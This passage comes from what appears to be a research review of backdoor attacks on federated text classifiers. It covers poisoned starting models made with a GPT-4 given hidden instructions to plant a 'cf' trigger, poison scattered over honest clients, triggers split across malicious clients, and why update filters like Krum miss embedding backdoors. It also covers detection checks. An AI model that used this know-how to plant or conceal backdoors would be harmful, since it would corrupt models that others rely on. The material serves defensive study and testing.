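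Zhang and colleagues report a next-word test in which only 150 of 300,000 updates (0.05%) were poisoned, one per round in 150 attack rounds. With 100 clients per round, if 0.05% of clients were malicious and clients were selected at random, the poisoned updates would be spread across all 3,000 rounds. Honest training would then have about 20 rounds to weaken the backdoor between one poisoned update and the next. A low overall share of poisoned updates can therefore obscure how much their timing favours the attacker.

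In small federations of up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all members usually take part in every round. An attacker who compromises one member out of ten therefore controls 10% of the system and can poison every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found untargeted attacks using false data completely ineffective in such systems. They considered altered updates unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Li and colleagues' backdoor, however, needed only false data from one client in ten.

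For a small federation, a tester can reasonably poison one member and let it take part in every round. For a phone app, a better starting point is to select clients at random and poison 0.1% of them if the attacker uses false data, or 0.01% if the attacker alters updates. If simulating enough clients is impractical, the tester can space out the poisoned rounds to match the expected gap between them, and vary the spacing from run to run to reflect random selection. A separate run with frequent poisoning is still useful for testing whether the model can learn the backdoor at all, as long as the report doesn't present its success rate as a forecast for deployment.

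### Evidence from deployed systems

All the success rates and lifespans above come from simulations. None of these studies documents a backdoor attack on a deployed federated text model. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention three deployments, none of which is a sentiment classifier: Gboard's next-word prediction, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

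Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could already have discovered and used a method as simple as theirs, but they offer no example. None of these studies documents such a case, but this is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because an operator could run a backdoored model without noticing.

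## Backdoors that enter through the starting model or scattered data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling any client. The shared model may already contain the backdoor when the server first sends it out, or a few poisoned reviews may have reached the datasets of many honest clients. In both cases every client trains as it should, so a defence that looks for unusual client updates has little to detect.

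### A language model that writes poisoned reviews

*GPT-FL* (2023) describes a way to give federated training a better starting model. The clients tell the server which labels they use, and the server uses a generative model to produce examples for each label. The server trains the starting model on these examples, and the clients then train it further on their private data. Whoever controls the generative model can therefore influence the starting model.

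Li and colleagues simulated an attacker with that control by giving GPT-4 hidden standing instructions and a few examples, which made it append "cf" to some positive reviews and label them negative. GPT-4 did not need to be retrained. The server collected 10,000 synthetic examples resembling SST-2 and trained DistilBERT on them. Clients then trained the classifier on clean SST-2 reviews for 50 rounds, in the same 100-client and ten-client systems used for the tests with one poisoned client.

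The earlier tests, which used a clean starting model, serve as the comparison. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on AG-News, a set of news items in four classes, with the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" appended to the text as the trigger. The last column of the table compares the poisoned starting model with an unattacked system.

| Dataset and system | Success, one poisoned client | Success, poisoned starting model | Change in clean accuracy |
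|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, 100 clients, IID | 65.76% | 99.77% | −0.58 points |
| SST-2, 100 clients, non-IID | 63.74% | 99.54% | −0.12 |
| SST-2, 10 clients, IID | 100.00% | 99.77% | −0.46 |
| SST-2, 10 clients, non-IID | 100.00% | 99.77% | +0.46 |
| AG-News, 100 clients, IID | 7.53% | 93.76% | −0.03 |
| AG-News, 100 clients, non-IID | 7.22% | 96.09% | +0.03 |
| AG-News, 10 clients, IID | 98.92% | 95.57% | −0.05 |
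| AG-News, 10 clients, non-IID | 98.54% | 98.98% | −1.21 |

The poisoned starting model clearly outperformed the poisoned client only in the large system. There, the server picked the poisoned client occasionally, whereas the starting model gave every client the backdoor at once. In the small system, the two attacks did about equally well. The AG-News results are easier to interpret than the SST-2 results because their attack-free baseline was far lower, at most 2.26%.

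*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) gives the poisoning rate as 20%, but the instructions printed in the paper specify 10%. The paper defines the rate as a share of each class other than the target. If half of the SST-2 reviews are positive, 20% of the positive ones is 10% of the total, which would explain the mismatch for that dataset. It would not explain the mismatch for AG-News, where 20% of the three non-target classes is 15% of the total and the instructions again specify 10%.

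Both figures are the proportions the attacker requested, and a language model may not produce them exactly, so anyone who repeats the experiment should count the triggered reviews. A tester can poison clean reviews directly instead of using a compromised language model.

The experiment shows little about how an attacker would get into this position. Li and colleagues assume that the server obtains an open-source language model that someone has already tampered with. In their test, however, the tampering consists of written instructions, which whoever runs the model can read and delete. A company that resells access to a language model could hide such instructions from its customers. A backdoor in the model's weights would be harder to notice, but they did not test one.

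*Unveiling Backdoor Risks* also tested "cf" on SST-2 in a federation whose clients first train on the shared synthetic reviews and then compare their predictions on those reviews, instead of averaging weights. When all clients used DistilBERT, poisoned synthetic reviews gave attack success rates of 98.92% (IID) and 93.37% (non-IID) with 50 clients, and 92.61% (IID) and 76.94% (non-IID) with five. The attack therefore does not depend on FedAvg, although it was weaker in the five-client non-IID system.

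In the same tests, for the comparison with one poisoned client, Li, Wu and Wang added correctly labelled reviews containing "cf" to the shared synthetic data, intending to help that client's backdoor spread. With 50 clients and IID data, the success rate was only 0.22%, compared with 38.24% when nobody attacked, probably because the correctly labelled examples had trained the classifiers to ignore "cf". With five clients, the success rate was still 94.68%, so this accidental defence failed against an attacker who took part in every round.

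### Why update filters have nothing to single out

A server that filters updates compares what the clients send back. In this attack, the backdoor is already in the shared model the clients receive, and their updates come from training on clean reviews. Rejecting every update would therefore leave the backdoor in place. Under FedAvg, only honest updates can weaken the backdoor, so a filter that shrinks or discards them could help preserve it.

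Li and colleagues claim that their attack evades existing defences, but they did not test any. Three of the researchers later tested defences in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024). On AG-News with ten clients and IID data, the attack succeeded 76.07% of the time without a defence. Capping the length of updates reduced this to 71.34%, and Krum, which keeps only the update it rates most reliable, reduced it to 75.21%. This test was harder on the defences than the 2023 design would have been, because the server trained the shared model again on the poisoned synthetic text after averaging in each round. That would have restored a backdoor that the clients had weakened.

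In *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, Bi and Li (2024) limit how strongly the shared model's internal units can respond, because triggered inputs tend to produce unusually large responses. They tested this defense only on images.

### Does fast convergence protect the backdoor?

Honest clients might be expected to erase the backdoor as they train. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier with a good start needs only a few rounds to converge, so the backdoor is still there when training is finished. A formula from Kurita and colleagues helps to test this explanation. If a client takes one step on clean reviews with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor loss changes by approximately

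$$-\,\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(w)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(w)$$

The two gradients measure how the clean loss and the backdoor loss respond to small changes in the weights. When they point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so training on clean reviews raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. This effect is small if the model already fits the clean reviews, because the clean gradient is then small (the convergence argument). It is also small if the learning rate is low or if the two losses depend on different weights, as they partly do when the trigger is a rare word.

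Li and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does rule out the simplest version of their own explanation, that the backdoor survives because training stops early. The clients trained for all 50 rounds, and the success rate with 100 clients dropped only slightly.

The 2024 follow-up suggests that convergence does not always protect the attacker's backdoor. In one test on images with ten clients, Li, Wu and Wang poisoned only the data for the starting model and used clean synthetic images in later rounds. The attack's success rate was high at first but gradually fell to 10%. They concluded that clean training had made the model forget the backdoor by the time it converged. When the server kept training on poisoned images, the success rate stayed above 80%.

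That result may not hold for an appended word. The image clients used a learning rate 100 times that of the 2023 text clients, although learning rates for different networks are hard to compare. The server also trained on clean synthetic images in every round, which gave the model more opportunity to forget the backdoor. On AG-News, the 2023 attack did better without repeated poisoning than the 2024 attack with it (95.57% against 76.07% with ten clients and IID data). The two setups differed in other ways, but repeated poisoning is evidently not essential for text.

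Experiments with centrally trained classifiers suggest that the learning rate strongly affects whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT and then trained it on clean SST-2 reviews. At a learning rate of 0.00002, most of their attacks kept a success rate near 100%. At 0.00005 and with smaller batches, the success rate was only 39.5% for ordinary poisoning and 63.1% for their strongest method, compared with 6.3% for an unpoisoned model. Switching optimiser or adding weight decay made no difference.

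*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested values up to 0.0001, where ordinary poisoning succeeded only 12.0% of the time, close to the unpoisoned model's 8.9%. The paper also found that clean training changes mainly the upper layers of BERT. A variant that also planted the backdoor in the lower layers still succeeded 56.5% of the time.

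Li and colleagues' clients trained at 0.00001, half the lowest of these rates. A low learning rate and a rare trigger word are therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the backdoor's survival as fast convergence. A tester can check by repeating the simulation with client learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.0001, and recording when clean accuracy levels off. If the attack's success rate falls sharply at the higher rates even though the classifier converges sooner, fast convergence did not protect the backdoor. The simulation should also run well past 50 rounds, since some services keep retraining their classifiers indefinitely.

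### Poisoned text spread over honest clients

The second route also needs no control over the server's data. An attacker posts false reviews or publishes a poisoned dataset, and many organisations collect some of it. In the toy classifier with ten clients, one poisoned client moved the weight of "cf" by −8 in the first round, which moved the average by −0.8. If all ten clients hold a little poisoned text and each moves the weight by −0.8, the average is the same, but no client's update stands out.

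*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* studies this situation and describes the poisoned part of each update as a signal. Clients that hold poisoned text all push the model in a similar direction, so averaging preserves the signal while their other differences partly cancel. To measure it, the study subtracts the mean update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and scales the result to length one. This gives an estimated backdoor direction $v$. The server's combined update then splits into a part along $v$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

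$$\Delta = a\,v + r, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{a^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The ratio rose quickly early in training, peaked and then declined. According to the study, it declined because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on poisoned text, which then stops producing large changes. A low ratio late in training therefore does not mean the model is safe. The ratio was also highest when about half of the clients were affected. The study attributes the decline beyond that point to there being fewer clean clients, which makes the direction harder to estimate, rather than to a weaker backdoor.

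Only someone who already knows which clients hold poisoned text can calculate this ratio. It can help a tester understand a simulation, but a real server cannot use it to detect an attack.

In the experiments, ten clients trained two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, for 100 rounds to answer quiz questions. They trained only small added matrices, called adapters, and left the original weights fixed. The triggers were either the common word "Firstly" or rare strings that included "cf". With 10% of the data poisoned and spread over the clients, success rates ranged from 92.79% to 99.51%, and "Firstly" worked about as well as the rare strings. That may be because quiz questions seldom contain "Firstly" either.

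When 2% of the data at every client was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, and at 6% it succeeded about 95% of the time. When 10% of the data was poisoned at only one of the ten clients, it succeeded less than 1% of the time, and with four such clients, more than 60%. Those four clients' poisoned examples made up 4% of all the data, twice the share that gave more than 70% success when spread evenly. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, spreading them across more clients seems to help the attacker.

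In the study, Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses frequency patterns in the updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned text. They failed once most clients did, because the clean updates were then the unusual ones. The claim in the study's abstract that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective therefore overstates the results.

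None of these studies tried scattered poison on a small sentiment classifier. The only comparable result is for a single poisoned client in ten, which achieved less than 1% here but 100% in Li and colleagues' test with DistilBERT. One likely reason is that adapter training leaves the embedding of "cf" fixed, so the backdoor has to share the adapters with what honest clients are learning. A classifier that trains all its weights can store the backdoor in an embedding that honest clients hardly change. Scattered poison should therefore work at least as well on such a classifier, but this needs testing.

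The number of affected clients also depends on the size of each client's dataset. If 2% of all reviews are poisoned and each organisation holds thousands, practically every client is affected. If each client is a phone with 20 reviews, about a third will hold at least one poisoned review ($1-0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). Affected clients are then a minority again, and a filter might recognise them. The ten-client experiments do not cover this case.

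The server cannot read the clients' text, so each client has to screen its own data and may hold too few poisoned examples to recognise them. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) had each of ten clients run an existing detector on its own data, of which 10% was poisoned. Depending on the model and trigger, the detector found between 47% and 79% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still succeeded between 22% and 92% of the time.

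In the method proposed in *ProtegoFed*, each client calculates how every training example would change the model, groups similar examples and sends the server only a summary of each group. The server compares these summaries across clients, which helps even a client with mostly poisoned data identify the poisoned group. *ProtegoFed* reports that this found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The method requires all clients to cooperate honestly, and the tests again used large language models instead of small classifiers.

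### Checks before the first round

Synthetic reviews are easier to check than client data because the server can read them. If 10% end in "cf", a person who reads 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% do, the chance falls to about 39%, so the server should also count words automatically.

The count should show how often reviews ending in each word are labelled negative. If a word unrelated to sentiment ends 20 reviews in a balanced set, all 20 would be negative by chance about once in a million cases. A set of 10,000 reviews with 10% poisoned would contain about 1,000 that end in "cf", all labelled negative. Words such as "awful" will also end mostly negative reviews, but a person can quickly dismiss those. Repeating the count for first words, words anywhere in the text and short phrases covers triggers in other positions and sentence triggers.

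A classifier from an independent source provides a second check. Suppose it is 90% accurate and "cf" has no effect on it. It would disagree with about 900 of the 9,000 correct labels and about 900 of the 1,000 false ones, so about half of the texts it disagrees on would end in "cf".

If the starting model comes from elsewhere, Kurita and colleagues recommend comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the one the original publisher gives. They note that this check is only as trustworthy as the publisher. It reveals an altered copy, but not a model that was poisoned at the source. It doesn't help in Li and colleagues' scenario, where the server trains the poisoned model itself.

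Kurita and colleagues also propose searching the model for its trigger. They insert every word in the vocabulary into a sample of texts, measure how often each word flips the label, and plot this rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. In a sentiment model and a toxicity model, their trigger words stood out as rare words with very high flip rates. The triggers were less distinct in a spam filter, where the attack had been weaker.

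To search for a suffix trigger, the tester should append each vocabulary word to the sample reviews. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a sample of 30 positive reviews, this takes 900,000 classifications, and retesting the 100 most suspicious words on 500 reviews adds 50,000. The search is best done before the first round, because training by honest clients can weaken the backdoor. If the starting model is a general language model that does not yet output sentiment labels, the tester first has to train a copy on trusted reviews, using a low learning rate to avoid hiding the backdoor.

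This search misses triggers that need several words. Li, Song and colleagues trained a model to respond to "cf bb" but not to either string alone, and searching single words did not reveal the trigger. The same 30,000-word vocabulary has about 900 million ordered pairs, far too many to try this way.

If a check finds a backdoor, the server should remove the poisoned reviews and train a new classifier from a trusted model. Clients cannot reliably remove the backdoor by training with a higher learning rate, since Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack still succeeded 63.1% of the time after such training.

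## How word triggers differ from pixel triggers

Most methods for testing federated backdoors come from research on images, where the trigger is usually a small patch of pixels, so their results may not all carry over to an appended word such as "cf". In *Dim-Krum*, Zhang, Su and Sun (2022) argue that backdoors are harder to defend against in text than in images because poisoned updates stand out less. (This is not the Zhang team that developed Neurotoxin.) Their theory is useful, but the experiments they compare differ in much more than the kind of data.

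### Changing the input

A model receives an image as numbers on a continuous scale, so an attacker can make every pixel one per cent brighter without changing what people see in the picture. Words have no such scale, and Chen and colleagues point out that adding 0.5 to the word "movie" is meaningless. The smallest edit to a text changes a whole character, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when adding a "k" turns "not" into "knot".

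Changing the words of a review to add a trigger can distort the attack success rate. If the change alters the review's meaning, a sound model should change its label, and the tester would count that correct answer as a successful attack. A patch in the corner of a photograph rarely causes this problem because the subject is still visible. A suffix such as "cf" also largely avoids it because it doesn't change the reviewer's own words.

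Text also allows changes that readers cannot see. Chen and colleagues used characters that take up no space on the screen, and their models treated any word containing one as unknown. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5. Software that strips these characters before tokenisation would remove the trigger, so a tester should use the same cleaning steps as the real service.

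### Finding room for the trigger

Attackers usually put a trigger where it hides the least information, so that clean accuracy doesn't suffer. In a photograph, that is often a corner away from the object. Chen and colleagues note that a text has no obviously unimportant place, since any word may convey the sentiment. An appended suffix avoids this problem because, unlike a patch that covers some of an image's pixels, it leaves the original text intact unless the text is so long that truncation removes some of it.

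Chen and colleagues also say that position matters less in image models, because convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears. This is a property of the network, and some text classifiers share it. Zhang and colleagues used a convolutional one in their main experiments, so the sensitivity of LSTMs and transformers to word order cannot explain the gap they found between text and images.

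Cropping can cut off a trigger in an image, much as truncation can cut off a word at the end of a text. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) trained a federated classifier on sketches of 28 by 28 pixels, with a white 32-pixel pattern placed one pixel from the bottom-right corner as the trigger. The preprocessing enlarges each sketch to 256 pixels a side and keeps the central 224, which removes 1.75 of the original pixels from every edge. If the pattern was added before this step, as the paper's description suggests, the crop removed most of the pattern's outermost row and column. Testers comparing the two kinds of trigger should therefore check the input the model receives in both cases.

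### Where the model stores the backdoor

In federated learning, the most important difference is probably that a rare word has its own row of weights in the model's embedding matrix, and honest clients barely change that row. Zhang and colleagues' text classifier has a vocabulary of 25,000 entries and stores 300 weights for each one, including "cf". Its embeddings therefore contain 7.5 million weights, or nearly 90% of the model.

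An image classifier slides the same small filters over every image, so it has no separate row for a patch. Honest clients adjust those filters with every batch, and an attacker who teaches the filters to respond to a patch has to compete with that training. This may help explain why Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoors suddenly lose accuracy in their image classifier but not in their next-word predictor.

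This difference does not always hold. A trigger sentence made of everyday words shares its embedding rows with honest text. Some image networks pass the filters' output to a layer with separate weights for each part of the image. If honest images are always black in one corner, training on them does little to change how that layer responds to white pixels there.

The attacker's options also depend on which weights the clients train. Perifanis and Pavlidis froze the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so clients trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 weights. The backdoor could then work only if the frozen part already produced different features for sketches with and without the pattern. Adapter training limits backdoors in text models in a similar way.

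### Searching for a stronger trigger

An attacker can use gradients to improve a pixel trigger. Wang and colleagues tested a single attack framework on both images and text. For images, it repeatedly adjusts the trigger $T$ by a small step of size $\alpha$:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T - \alpha\,\nabla_T \cos\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of scores the current model gives image $x$, and the cosine measures how similar the scores are with and without the trigger. Each step makes the two sets of scores less alike.

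An attacker can't adjust a token directly by following a gradient. The gradient can show which way to move a word's embedding, but there may be no real word at the new point. Gradients can still suggest words to try, though the attacker has to test each one as a whole word. For text, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of rare words and searched for where to put them. They replaced the token at each position with a placeholder, measured how much the model's prediction changed, and put the trigger words where the change was largest.

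An attacker who controls a client can keep the trigger word fixed and use gradients to adjust its embedding, which is part of the model, as in Yoo and Kwak's attack. With a pixel trigger, the attacker can use gradients to adjust the input itself.

Some image triggers are as hard to tune as words. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. According to the paper, an attacker cannot use gradients to refine the colour or shape of such an object, because the edits are discrete. The fairest image trigger to compare with the word "cf" is a fixed patch or object, since an optimised pattern would give the image attack an extra advantage.

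### Dividing a trigger among clients

Several malicious clients can each teach the model part of a pixel trigger. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, Xie and colleagues' distributed backdoor attack (DBA). Each malicious client adds its own small patch to some of its training images and gives them the same target label. No client trains on the complete pattern. At test time, the attacker puts all the patches on one image, and their effects combine.

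According to Hao and colleagues, training each malicious client on its own patch of the trigger worked considerably better than training them all on the same large trigger. They also criticise this method because the attacker has to choose the shape and position of each patch by hand and the clients train on their patches independently.

The toy classifier with ten clients shows why dividing a trigger can help, and how this can work with rare words. Suppose four clients are malicious. If all four train the weight of "cf" to −8 while the other six leave it unchanged, the average after one round is −3.2. If each of the four instead trains the weight of a different rare word to −8, each word's average weight is −0.8. Appending all four words still lowers a review's score by 3.2, enough to flip a review that scores +3.

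The divided trigger does better in later rounds. After $k$ rounds, the two approaches add

$$-8\left(1-0.6^k\right) \quad\text{and}\quad -32\left(1-0.9^k\right)$$

to the review's score. A review that scores +9 is still out of reach for the single word, but the four words together flip it in round 4.

This works because the toy classifier adds up the separate effects of each word. An ordinary sentence is harder to divide. If one malicious client trains on "I watched" and another on "3D movie", honest clients keep retraining the model on those common words, and either fragment may activate the backdoor in a clean review. The malicious clients also cannot train the model to respond only to the whole sentence, because none of them trains on it. A single token such as "cf" cannot be divided, since "c" and "f" are different tokens from "cf".

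These predictions come from a simple model, and a transformer may not simply add the effects of several words. Tests of a divided phrase should measure the success rate for each part alone and for the whole phrase. Long gaps between poisoned rounds may also weaken a divided trigger, as Yoo and Kwak found.

### Relative backdoor strength

Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. Zhang and colleagues' theory describes how often this fails for a single weight in the model. Honest clients' updates to that weight have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much they vary. A poisoned update varies by the same amount, but the backdoor shifts it by $\Delta$. The relative backdoor strength is

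$$r = \frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}$$

A shift of 0.01 is easy to see if honest updates vary by 0.001, and hard to see if they vary by 0.1.

The theory counts an error when the poisoned update is closer to the honest mean than an honest update is. To calculate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues assume that the updates follow a normal distribution. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and take $\Delta$ to be positive. The honest update is then $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_1$, the poisoned one is $\mu+\Delta+\sigma\varepsilon_2$, and an error occurs when

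$$|r+\varepsilon_2| < |\varepsilon_1|$$

Squaring both sides and factorising gives

$$(r+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)(r+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_1) < 0$$

so exactly one of the two brackets must be negative. Each bracket is normally distributed with mean $r$ and variance 2, and the two are independent. The chance that a given bracket is negative is therefore $\Phi(-r/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Either one can be the negative one, which gives

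$$P_{\text{error}} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

For $r=0.5$, the two values of $\Phi$ are about 0.638 and 0.362, and the chance of an error is about 46%. For $r=3$, they are about 0.983 and 0.017, and the chance of an error is about 3%.

| Relative backdoor strength | Chance of error |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 14% |
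| 3 | 3% |

These figures compare the poisoned client with only one honest client. Suppose a server knows the honest mean and rejects whichever of ten clients is furthest from it. Under the same assumptions, it would reject the poisoned client about 13% of the time at $r=0.5$, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, and about 85% of the time at $r=3$.

A real update contains many weights, and small shifts can add up. For a set of weights $A$, Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of error is below

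$$\frac{4\sum_{i\in A}\sigma_i^2\left(\sigma_i^2+\Delta_i^2\right)}{\left(\sum_{i\in A}\Delta_i^2\right)^2}$$

If 10,000 weights each have a relative strength of 0.5, this limit is 0.8%, even though any one alone would be almost useless for detection. The calculation assumes the weights are independent, which they are not in a real network, so the true chance of error may be higher.

The formula also shows how a backdoor in one word's embedding can go unnoticed. Suppose the backdoor shifts 300 weights with a relative strength of 3, in a model with 8.5 million weights that all vary equally among honest clients. If the server compares all the weights, the formula's upper bound on the chance of error is above 1, which is uninformative, and a normal approximation puts the chance at about 32%. If the server compares only those 300 weights, the bound falls to about 0.2%. This is the reasoning behind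 Dim-Krum, a combining rule that compares clients only on the weights where they differ most.

### The measurements on text and images

Zhang and colleagues measured poisoned updates by their relative backdoor strength and by a distance ratio. To calculate the ratio, they added up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours and divided the poisoned client's total by the median client's. A ratio well above 1 makes the poisoned client easy to spot.

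When Zhang and colleagues compared updates over all the weights, the distance ratio and relative strength were both lower for text than for images. The distance ratio was far above 1 for images but below 1 for text, so the poisoned text update was closer to its neighbours than a typical honest update was. When they kept only the weights with the largest shifts, both measures rose for text, with the distance ratio going above 1, while the relative strength for images changed little.

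A ratio below 1 does not fit the theory well. If a poisoned update varies as much as an honest one and is also shifted, it should be further away on average. The poisoned text updates may have varied less than honest ones, perhaps because triggered reviews are easy to learn, so the client has smaller errors to correct.

When measuring relative strength, Zhang and colleagues assumed that honest updates vary equally for every weight, because estimates for individual weights were unstable. That assumption fits worst for the embedding of a rare word, which honest clients barely change. Its $\sigma$ is close to zero, so even a small shift has a very high relative strength. The measurements may therefore understate how conspicuous a word backdoor is to a server that examines the embeddings of rare words.

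The text and image experiments also used different networks and attacks. The text results were averaged over four datasets and came from a convolutional classifier attacked with a rare-word trigger. The image results came from LeNet, a small network with tens of thousands of weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They were averaged over three attacks, one of which, label flipping, used no trigger.

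Label flipping can behave very differently from a backdoor. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested both on their sketches. With half of the clients malicious, the pixel trigger succeeded 31.27% of the time, while relabelling circles as donuts had no measurable effect on how the model classified circles. Averaging the results of the two attacks gives little information about either one, and the image average should not be used to represent pixel triggers in general.

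### Is text harder to defend?

Zhang and colleagues also say that when one client in ten is malicious, text attacks easily exceed 95% success against most defences, whereas image attacks stay below 75% against nearly all typical defences and even under FedAvg. The image figure comes from an earlier study by Wan and Chen, which used different models and attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' results on text are more mixed than their summary. They tested four attacks with FedAvg and seven existing defences, and the average success rate exceeded 95% in 13 of the 32 combinations. Under FedAvg, a rare-word trigger succeeded 99.17% of the time and a trigger sentence 100%, but an attack that rewrites a text into a particular sentence structure succeeded only 78.83% of the time, not far above the image figure.

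The comparison under FedAvg also cannot show that text backdoors are harder to detect, because FedAvg has no detection step. If an image attack succeeds less than 75% of the time under FedAvg, the attack itself is weak. Relative backdoor strength may explain why a filter misses an update, but not a gap that exists without a filter.

Li and colleagues tested both text and images in one study. In the system with 100 clients, their poisoned starting model had an attack success rate above 99% on SST-2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rate was 74.43% with IID data and 78.59% with non-IID data. The attack-free baselines on CIFAR-10 were 8.13% and 0.59%, lower than on SST-2, so they do not account for the gap.

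The image trigger was a tennis ball, rather than a patch, in pictures of dogs that the attacker wanted the model to label as cats. A ball can vary in size and position, while the text trigger, "cf", is always the same token. The text model was a pre-trained DistilBERT with a clean accuracy of almost 90%, and the image model was a ResNet-18 with about 65% on IID data. The image clients also trained at a much higher learning rate, which may have erased more of the backdoor.

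Li and colleagues attribute the weaker image result to the single source class, since only dogs carried the trigger. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SST-2 has only two labels and its triggered reviews also came from a single class, the positive one. Herath and colleagues also put their blue cap only on stop signs and still achieved 96.6% with an ordinary backdoor attack.

With one poisoned client among 100, word triggers worked about as well on the text dataset AG-News as pixel triggers did on the image dataset CIFAR-10, with success rates between 5% and 11% on both. On SST-2, another text dataset, the success rate was about 65%.

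Other recent experiments vary just as widely. The next table gives success rates under FedAvg when every client takes part in every round.

| Experiment | Malicious clients | Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Li and colleagues, SST-2 | 1 of 10 | "cf" at the end | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues, four text datasets | 1 of 10 | Rare word | 99.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, four text datasets | 1 of 10 | Sentence structure | 78.8% |
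| Herath and colleagues, traffic signs, VGG-16 | 2 of 8 | Blue cap | 96.6% |
| Herath and colleagues, hair colour, VGG-16 | 2 of 8 | Sunglasses | 91.6% |
| Herath and colleagues, hair colour, ResNet-18 | 2 of 8 | Sunglasses | 77.2% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches, frozen extractor | 1 of 10 | Corner pattern | 0.7% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches, frozen extractor | 3 of 10 | Corner pattern | 21.9% |
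| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches, frozen extractor | 5 of 10 | Corner pattern | 31.3% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches, frozen extractor | 10 of 10 | Corner pattern | 54.7% |

Herath and colleagues' results are for their baseline attack, which trains on triggered images without enlarging the update. Switching the network from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, with the same hair-colour task and trigger, raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. Changing the task as well brought the rate close to the text results. However, a quarter of their clients were malicious, compared with a tenth in the text experiments.

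The sketch results show how much a frozen extractor can limit an attack. Even when all ten clients were malicious and a fifth of the training data carried the trigger, the backdoor succeeded only 54.7% of the time, compared with a background rate of 0.42%. These are single runs of 50 rounds, and longer training would probably have strengthened the backdoor because the success rate was still rising at the end. With five malicious clients, it rose from 27.3% to 31.3% in the last ten rounds.

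Poisoning one client in ten also had almost no effect in the 2026 study of instruction tuning, where clients trained only adapters. Evidently, a text backdoor does not always spread easily from a single client.

The choice of attack can affect the success rate even more than the choice of network. On one image task without a defence, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 9.43% for a basic fixed trigger and between 95.15% and 100% for six stronger attacks. Their own attack reached 95.71% on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on non-IID Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, when one malicious client took part every ten rounds. It approached 100% on Yelp reviews, but that test used IID data, a different network and five classes.

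A rare trigger word can work very well when one client in ten is malicious and clients train the whole text model, probably because honest clients don't change the word's embedding. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the one Zhang and colleagues make. It is still an open question whether text backdoors in general are harder to detect or remove than image backdoors.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

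A fair test would give the text and image attackers the same task and the same opportunities.

| Factor | Setting for both text and images |
|---|---|
| Task | Two balanced classes, with the trigger added to one of them |
| Network | Pre-trained transformers of similar size, with all weights trained |
| Starting point | Similar clean accuracy before the attack |
| Federation | Ten clients with equally large datasets, all taking part in every round under plain FedAvg |
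| Attack | One malicious client, the same poisoning rate and no enlarged updates |
| Trigger | One fixed word or patch that never appears in honest data, with no optimisation |
| Training | The same number of passes through the local data and the same number of rounds |
| Measurement | An attack-free baseline and several random seeds for each setting |

Some settings cannot be identical in the text and image experiments. A learning rate that suits a text model may work badly for an image model, so the tester should choose each model's learning rate on clean data before running any attack. There is also no natural way to equate the size of a word with the size of a patch. Testing several patch sizes would show whether the conclusion depends on patch size.

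If the word trigger succeeds 99% of the time and the pixel patch 75%, their updates may differ simply because one attack is stronger. Before comparing the relative backdoor strengths and adding defences, the tester can adjust the poisoning rates until both attacks succeed about 90% of the time under FedAvg. The spread of honest clients' updates should be measured for each weight over many clean runs, rather than assumed to be equal for all weights.

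The tester can also check whether the embedding row is the cause by doing a second set of runs in which the malicious client can train everything except the trigger word's embedding. If the text attack then weakens to the level of the image attack, the separate row probably explains most of the difference. If the attack stays just as strong, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how easily the model learns to use a token that is identical every time.

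## Defences at the server

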